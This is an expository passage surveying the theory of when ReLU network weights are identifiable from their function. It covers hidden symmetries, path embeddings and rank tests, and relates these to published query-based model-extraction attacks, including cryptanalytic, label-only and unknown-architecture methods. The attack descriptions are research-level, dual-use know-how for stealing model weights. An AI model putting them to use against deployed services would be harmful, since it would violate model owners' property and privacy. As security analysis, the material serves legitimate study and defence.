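Grillo and Montúfar construct networks with more freedom by putting two always-on units in the last hidden layer. Suppose the previous layer's outputs are a and b, and the always-on units compute p = a + 2b + 1 and q = 3a + b + 1. The network's two outputs include the terms 2p + q and p − q. We can replace p with

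p′ = p + 0.1q = 1.3a + 2.1b + 1.1,

which is still positive for all non-negative a and b. The output terms then become 2p′ + 0.8q and p′ − 1.1q, so neither output changes.

More generally, let W be the matrix whose two rows are the units' incoming weights and biases, and let V be the matrix of their outgoing weights. The two units together contribute VW to the function. For any invertible 2×2 matrix M close enough to the identity, MW still has only positive entries, so both units stay on. Replacing W with MW and V with VM⁻¹ preserves the contribution, because VM⁻¹MW = VW. M has four entries, and changing the two diagonal entries only rescales the units, which leaves two extra dimensions of hidden symmetry.

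Grillo and Montúfar use this construction to prove a theorem about architectures with at least two hidden layers. If every layer, including the input and output, has width at least two, and the last hidden layer has width at least four, then there is a nonempty open set of weights that are minimal but not identifiable. Minimal networks with hidden symmetries therefore have positive measure in the weight space of these architectures.

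Grillo and Montúfar's proof that the networks are minimal has a gap for some narrow architectures, because it counts two extra dimensions when there are four. A change in each always-on unit's bias can also be offset by the output biases, which adds the other two. The total of four agrees with the formula that Gegenfurtner and colleagues derive for always-on units. Grillo and Montúfar argue that removing a hidden unit lowers the maximum functional dimension by at least three, which is more than the two they count. With four extra dimensions, the reduction must be at least five for the argument to work.

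Removing a unit removes at least as many parameters as the sum of the widths of the two neighbouring layers. The argument therefore still works if this sum is at least five for every hidden layer, which is true whenever all widths are at least three. The theorem may well be true for narrower architectures too, but proving it would need a further argument.

### Products of weights along paths

For deeper networks, a test of identifiability must consider the whole network, because testing two adjacent layers at a time can give the wrong answer. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that, with three hidden layers of non-increasing width, the first two layers can be identifiable together, and so can the second and third, even when all three together are not.

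Stock and Gribonval describe a network through its paths. A full path runs from an input through one unit in each hidden layer to an output, and its value is the product of the weights along it. A path can also start at a hidden unit, and its value is then that unit's bias times the weights that follow. Each output's bias also counts as a path. The list of all these values is the network's embedding. The architecture (2, 2, 2, 1) has 15 paths: eight full paths, four that start in the first hidden layer, two that start in the second, and the output's bias.

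Rescaling a unit by a positive factor λ multiplies its incoming weights and bias by λ and divides its outgoing weights by λ. These factors cancel along any path that passes through the unit or starts at its bias, so every path value stays the same. They also cancel when λ is negative, but a negative λ can change the function, so equal path values alone do not guarantee equal functions. This ambiguity does not arise locally, because small enough changes to the weights preserve the sign of every nonzero weight.

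A path is active at an input if all the hidden units along it are on at that input. Each output is a sum over the active paths that end there. A full path contributes its value times the input variable where it starts, and a bias path contributes just its value. In the two-variable example, every unit is on beyond the bent curve in the upper right quadrant. The paths from x have values 1 and 1, those from y have values 1 and 2, and the second-layer biases contribute −1 and 1, so the sum is 2x + 3y, as before.

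Once we fix which units are on, the outputs are linear in the path values, though not in the weights. For almost all weights, a small enough change does not switch any unit on or off at a given finite set of inputs. Two networks this close together give the same outputs on those inputs exactly when the linear map determined by the activation pattern sends the difference between their path values to zero. The weights are locally identifiable from those inputs if this happens only when the two networks differ by rescaling.

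Full identifiability requires every hidden unit to have at least one nonzero incoming weight and one nonzero outgoing weight. Stock and Gribonval call such weights admissible. They also derive a condition for local identifiability at any depth. According to Bona-Pellissier and colleagues, this condition holds exactly when some finite set of inputs determines the weights locally. However, it does not provide such a set or a way to check whether a given set is sufficient.

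### A test on a finite set of inputs

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues use the path description to test whether a network's outputs on a given finite set of inputs locally determine its weights. They hold some weights fixed to remove the freedom to rescale. As the other weights vary, the path values form a smooth curved surface in a high-dimensional space. The path values that would produce the observed outputs form a flat set in the same space. The weights are locally identifiable exactly when the surface and the flat set meet at only one point near the network's own path values.

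If the surface and the flat set share no direction at the point where they meet, they cannot meet again nearby. Sharing no direction means that the rank of the derivative matrix on the chosen inputs equals the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units. For (2, 2, 2, 1), the rank must be 11. Each input gives one output and therefore one row, so at least 11 inputs are necessary, and a poor choice of 11 may not be enough.

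If the rank is lower, the weights may still be locally identifiable, just as a tangent line meets a circle at only one point even though the two have the same direction there. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues therefore give separate necessary and sufficient conditions, which they describe as close to each other. Both can be checked using only backpropagation, the standard method for computing a network's derivatives, and matrix rank calculations. Meeting the sufficient condition rules out other nearby solutions, but not distant ones.

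### Measurements on random networks

Grigsby and colleagues used the same kind of rank calculation to estimate how often random networks have the maximum functional dimension. They drew 5,000 sets of weights for each architecture, using a standard random initialisation with small random biases. Each network had one output, and its input and hidden layers all had the same width. They evaluated the derivatives at normally distributed random inputs, 100 times as many as the maximum possible functional dimension.

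With three hidden layers, 25% of networks reached the maximum at width 5, 48% at width 10 and 66% at width 15. With five hidden layers, only 1%, 3% and 5% did. When the researchers kept the input at five dimensions and widened only the hidden layers, the share fell slightly, so the improvement with width in the main experiment depended on widening the input too.

They suggest that greater depth makes units more likely to be off everywhere and gives later layers more chances to erase the effects of earlier ones. A larger input dimension makes folds in neighbouring layers more likely to cross. These explanations are tentative, and they do not fully explain why the dimensions in several architectures cluster at values separated by the width of the network. A unit that is always off would lower the dimension by twice the width, and a pair of units that are never on together would lower it by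 one, so neither accounts for the spacing.

The rank on a finite sample can be lower than the functional dimension but never higher. A network that reaches the maximum rank in the experiment therefore has the maximum functional dimension, and some of the others might reach it with different inputs. Grigsby and colleagues found that their conclusions did not depend on the number of inputs. The percentages don't measure how many networks are identifiable, because a network with the maximum dimension may have distant copies.

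Even so, the results suggest that the shares are lower for deeper networks than for those with two hidden layers. At width 5, the sign test gives about 85% for two hidden layers, whereas only 25% of the random networks with three hidden layers reached the maximum dimension. The two figures measure different properties and assume different distributions of biases, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A drop is plausible because the inputs to a third hidden layer may cover only part of the non-negative region, so a unit there can be always on or always off even when its weights have mixed signs.

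The experiment used only untrained networks, and Grigsby and colleagues left the effect of training for future work. They point out that when the functional dimension is low, the weights can move in more directions without changing the error. Some research suggests that training favours such flat regions. If it does, trained networks could have more hidden symmetries than random ones.

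## What identifiability implies for extracting a model from queries

Identifiability is neither necessary nor sufficient for exact extraction. It is not necessary because the goal is only to reproduce the target's function, and any weights that compute that function will do, including those related to the target's by a hidden symmetry. Papers on extraction usually call this goal functionally equivalent extraction. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, instead use "exact extraction" for recovering identical weights, and call that goal a strawman because rescaling alone makes it impossible for ReLU networks.

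Jagielski and colleagues point out that an attacker with a functionally equivalent copy can inspect the copy's internal representations, for example to see whether they reveal attributes of the input that the task doesn't need. If the target's weights are identifiable and the copy has the same architecture, each hidden unit in the copy matches one in the target up to scale, so the findings also apply to the target. If there is a hidden symmetry, the copy's units may compute something different from the target's, and the findings may not apply.

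Identifiability guarantees that different networks disagree on some input, but it gives no way to find that input, so it is not sufficient for extraction. Suppose the target is 6·ReLU(x − a) and we don't know a. For any a, the function's values on the whole line determine its weights up to rescaling. But if every query so far has returned zero, a could be anywhere beyond the largest input we tried, so no fixed number of queries is enough for every a.

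### From folds to a reconstruction

The uniqueness proofs suggest a procedure because they work backwards from the folds. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) develops one that needs only the network's outputs at chosen inputs. It searches along random lines for points where the slope changes, and estimates the direction of the fold at each. Folds that continue straight across the whole input space belong to the first layer, and they give that layer's weights and biases up to scale and sign. The procedure then follows the other folds to where they cross ones it has already identified. The bend at a crossing gives the weight between the two units, through a calculation like the one in the two-variable example. Repeating this for each layer also reveals how many layers and units there are.

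Rolnick and Körding prove that this works for almost all networks in which every fold is visible and the folds of any two connected units cross. Grillo and Montúfar use a similar fold-crossing condition, and show that if one network meets it, so does every generic network with the same function. An extractor can't check either condition in advance, because both concern folds it has yet to find. If the folds of two connected units never cross, the weight between the units may have no effect on the function. The procedure still recovers the weights for the crossings it finds.

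Signs take longer to recover because a fold doesn't show on which side its unit is active. The procedure determines one layer's signs while it recovers the next layer, from how the earlier units change a later unit's slope in different regions. This step can't determine the signs of the last hidden layer, because no hidden layer follows it. The output's slopes may determine them, but in some networks, such as the two-variable example, either sign is possible. A copier can then choose either one, if the rest of the copy fits the choice.

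The experiments covered fewer cases than the theorem. Rolnick and Körding used untrained networks, networks trained on MNIST (a standard set of handwritten digit images) and networks trained to memorise 1,000 random points. They recovered the first layer of networks with two to four hidden layers, and the second layer of networks with two hidden layers. The errors were very small, and the number of queries for the first layer grew in proportion to its width. In the second layer, the procedure sometimes missed a small fraction of the weights. Rolnick and Körding expect the number of queries to stay close to the number of weights in favourable cases, but they don't prove a bound for deeper layers. They acknowledge that adding noise to the outputs defeats the method.

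### How many queries extraction can take

In the worst case, extraction requires very many queries. Jagielski and colleagues consider inputs with at least k coordinates between 0 and 1, each of which can take p values. They prove that extracting some class of networks of width 3k and depth 2 requires Θ(p^k) queries, a number that grows in proportion to p^k, even if the attacker sees the full numerical output.

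Each network in the class outputs zero except inside one small box. Three units per coordinate confine the function to the box, and there are p^k possible boxes. A query that returns zero rules out only one of them. Images with 8-bit pixels have p = 256, so there are about 17 million boxes for k = 3 and about 10²⁴ for k = 10. (The published formula makes the function zero everywhere when k is 2 or more, but doubling one scaling factor repairs it.)

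Their second theorem is that, given the weights of two networks, it is NP-hard to test whether they compute the same function on inputs whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. NP-hard problems have no known efficient algorithm. The proof compares the zero function with a network that is nonzero only when some subset of a given list of numbers adds up to a given target. Finding such a subset is a well-known hard problem.

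This proof requires the inputs to be restricted to 0 and 1. If they could be any real numbers, some input would make the weighted sum equal the target, and the two functions would obviously differ. The theorem is therefore compatible with Gegenfurtner and colleagues' polynomial-time test for generic networks with two hidden layers.

Under suitable conditions, extraction is efficient. Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for networks with two hidden layers, which they count as three layers. It doesn't need to know the widths, but it has these conditions:

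- the first hidden layer is no wider than the input;
- whatever non-negative values the first layer outputs, changing any one of them slightly changes the network's output;
- the weights avoid coincidences by a margin δ.

The running time and the number of queries are then polynomial in the number of inputs, the widths and log(1/δ). The second condition rules out the box networks, which are flat almost everywhere, but holds for most networks whose second hidden layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first. The third condition is mild, because adding a tiny random amount to each weight almost always produces a large enough margin.

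Daniely and Granot avoid the sign problem instead of solving it. Since ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u, a wrong sign changes the function only by a linear term, so they allow the copy to have an extra linear term. In this form the two-variable example becomes

(ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(y) + 1) + ReLU(ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 1),

where the first bracket replaces the always-on unit. The formula reproduces the function exactly, although the function does not determine the original weights.

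### Nearly equal functions with distant weights

The uniqueness theorems assume that two functions are exactly equal. Real queries have limited precision, so they can only show that two functions nearly agree, and this says much less about the weights. Consider

n·ReLU(x) − n·ReLU(x − 1/n²).

A ReLU network with two hidden units can compute a function that rises from 0 to 1/n over an interval of length 1/n² and then stays at 1/n. For n = 10,000, this function never exceeds 0.0001, so it is very close to the zero function, which a network with all weights zero computes. But its slope is n on the interval and 0 elsewhere, so the slope changes by n at each end. In any network with two hidden units that computes this function, each unit's incoming and outgoing weights must therefore multiply to n or −n, and at least one of them has size √n or more, which here is 100. As n grows, the function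 approaches the zero function even though the weights needed to compute it move further from zero.

Two networks with one hidden layer can have close outputs on a bounded interval but weights that are far apart, even if both networks are identifiable. Suppose one of them is the all-zero network, which is not identifiable. Almost all weights are identifiable with one hidden layer, so a slight random change to both networks would make them identifiable. Their outputs would still be close, and their weights would still be far apart if we scale each unit so that its incoming and outgoing weights have the same size.

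Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019), in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks with the ReLU activation function?*, study when this can't happen. They call a family of networks inverse stable if, for any weights Γ in the family and any function g that the family can compute, some weights Φ in the family compute g and satisfy

‖Φ − Γ‖ ≤ s·‖g − f_Γ‖^α,

where f_Γ is the function that Γ computes, and s and α are positive constants. A two-input version of the steep example shows that this fails when we measure the distance between functions by their values. Measuring the difference in slopes removes that example, but four others remain. They involve units with badly unbalanced incoming and outgoing weights, units with the same direction, and units with opposite directions.

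After excluding these cases, Berner and colleagues prove inverse stability for networks with one hidden layer and no biases, with s = 4 and α = ½. If the slopes of two such functions differ by at most 10⁻⁶ everywhere, some set of weights within 0.004 of the first network's produces the second function. They leave open the case of deeper networks, where each unit can discard part of the information it receives.

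It helps that fold-based methods measure slopes. But an extractor has to estimate a slope by subtracting two outputs and dividing by the distance between the inputs, and a small distance magnifies any error in the outputs.

In practice, an extracted network can also match the target's outputs almost exactly without matching its weights. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) extracted networks whose outputs matched the target's to within 2⁻⁴⁵ (about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴) on all but at most a billionth of inputs, but their procedure for pairing the copy's weights with the target's failed. Either hidden symmetries or poor inverse stability could produce this result.

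### Attacks on deeper networks

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov treated the weights as a cryptographic key and extended extraction to ReLU networks with any number of hidden layers. Their attack requires the network's raw numerical output. According to *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the attack can find neurons' signs efficiently in contractive networks, whose layers don't widen. In expansive networks it has to try combinations of signs, which takes exponential time. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues reduced this to polynomial time for some expansive networks. In later tests, their method commonly got some signs wrong, and one uncorrected error can ruin the recovery of deeper layers.

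Layers that widen cause more trouble for extraction than for uniqueness, since Grillo and Montúfar's uniqueness theorem allows them. Chen and colleagues found that a family of weight-recovery methods, including the 2020 one, doesn't apply to highly expansive networks, and they leave this as an open problem.

They mainly studied PReLU, a leaky ReLU whose slope for negative numbers is learned. The 2020 method for finding signs fails on PReLU because a unit never switches off completely, and Phuong and Lampert's argument about signs fails for the leaky ReLU for much the same reason. Chen and colleagues found another way to recover the signs, along with the learned slopes, and extracted complete networks in experiments, including some trained on MNIST. So networks aren't safe from extraction just because one proof or method fails on their activation function.

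### When only the label is available

A classifier computes a number, called a logit, for each possible label and chooses the label with the largest logit. Many services show only the label. Labels don't determine the logits, because adding the same function to every logit, or multiplying every logit by the same positive number, leaves the labels unchanged. The uniqueness theorems assume that we know the network's numerical function, so they don't apply directly when we see only labels. The natural goal is then a copy that gives the same labels.

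Much of the fold geometry also disappears, because folds are visible only where they meet the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the label changes. Suppose the two-variable example labels an input "yes" when f is above 6. The boundary is then the segment from (3, 0) to (0, 2), a ray straight down from (3, 0) and a ray straight left from (0, 2). Its two bends reveal the coordinate axes, but the boundary never touches the bent fold. The function 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(y) is above 6 for exactly the same inputs, so a network with one hidden layer can reproduce every label.

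*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) reports that earlier researchers had regarded label-only access as a defence against exact extraction. The paper presented the first attack in this setting, which took exponential time. In 2025 Carlini and colleagues described a polynomial-time method, which assumes that finding points where each unit's fold meets the decision boundary doesn't take too many queries.

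Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute this assumption. They trained 20-layer networks with 256 units per hidden layer on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. They measured how often each layer's most extreme units switched on or off in response to random inputs, and found that this probability fell exponentially with depth. In a search that collected a million points where the decision boundary met a fold, the number found for each unit was roughly proportional to how often that unit switched. Missing a unit that is almost always on causes errors in later layers.

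Their evidence concerns random search on networks trained in one way, so it doesn't prove that every algorithm needs exponentially many queries. The difficulty also depends on whether the goal is to recover the original weights or only to copy the function. Ito and colleagues propose a method that accounts for units that rarely or never switch by their effects on the next layer. The copy is correct as long as these units stay in their usual state, even though its weights may differ from the original's. If a unit is always on, the function doesn't determine its weights, so the copy loses nothing by not recovering them. If the unit changes state on one input in a trillion, its fold exists and can make the weights identifiable in theory, but an extractor will probably never find it.

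In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026), the same researchers completed label-only extractions of networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 units, trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Each copy gave the same label as its target on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. That falls short of exact extraction, and because the inputs were random noise, the figure does not measure agreement on real images. On a larger network, with five hidden layers of 128 units, they tested only sign recovery and got 506 of 510 signs right. They note that a rival demonstration by Carlini and colleagues used an artificial network with untrained weights.

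### Unknown architectures and limited precision

Identifiability results compare networks with the same architecture, and until recently almost all practical attacks assumed that the attacker knew this architecture. A ReLU function can't fully determine its architecture, because a larger network with idle units can compute the same function. But the folds can reveal the layers and units that the target uses. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, recovered both the architecture and the weights of fully connected ReLU networks from raw outputs. Their method relies on the recognisable traces that a wrong guess for a layer's width leaves in the recovered weights. Their experiments included expansive networks.

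Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, did something similar for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at many positions in an image. They recovered the architecture of every network they tested, from either raw outputs or labels. The theorems about generic weights are of little use for these networks, because a convolution written as a fully connected layer has many zero weights and many repeated ones, and "almost all weights" can exclude such coincidences. The zeros helped the extraction, because their pattern reveals the size and spacing of the convolution. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, also adds creases where two values tie, and these are not folds of any ReLU unit.

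Numerical precision remains a more serious limit. Most attacks assume 64-bit arithmetic, while many deployed models use 16 bits. In the usual 16-bit format, numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.001 apart. If we estimate a slope from two such outputs at inputs 0.01 apart, rounding alone can cause an error of about 0.1. Rounding also changes the function itself, since at a fine enough scale the outputs form a staircase instead of linear pieces.

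Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, reduce the error by using all of a network's outputs at once. When one unit switches, the slopes of all the outputs change by multiples of the same vector, so each output gives another measurement of that vector. Combining these measurements improved the recovery of weights, especially in 32-bit arithmetic. If the unit is in the last hidden layer, the change in slopes also reveals its outgoing weights up to a common factor, but according to the paper, this extra information does not directly strengthen attacks on complete networks. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, conclude that the polynomial-time query attacks work only on relatively small or simple networks, typically with 64-bit arithmetic. They judge that the attacks do not apply to the larger 16-bit convolutional networks they study, which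 include the 21-layer image classifier ResNet-18.
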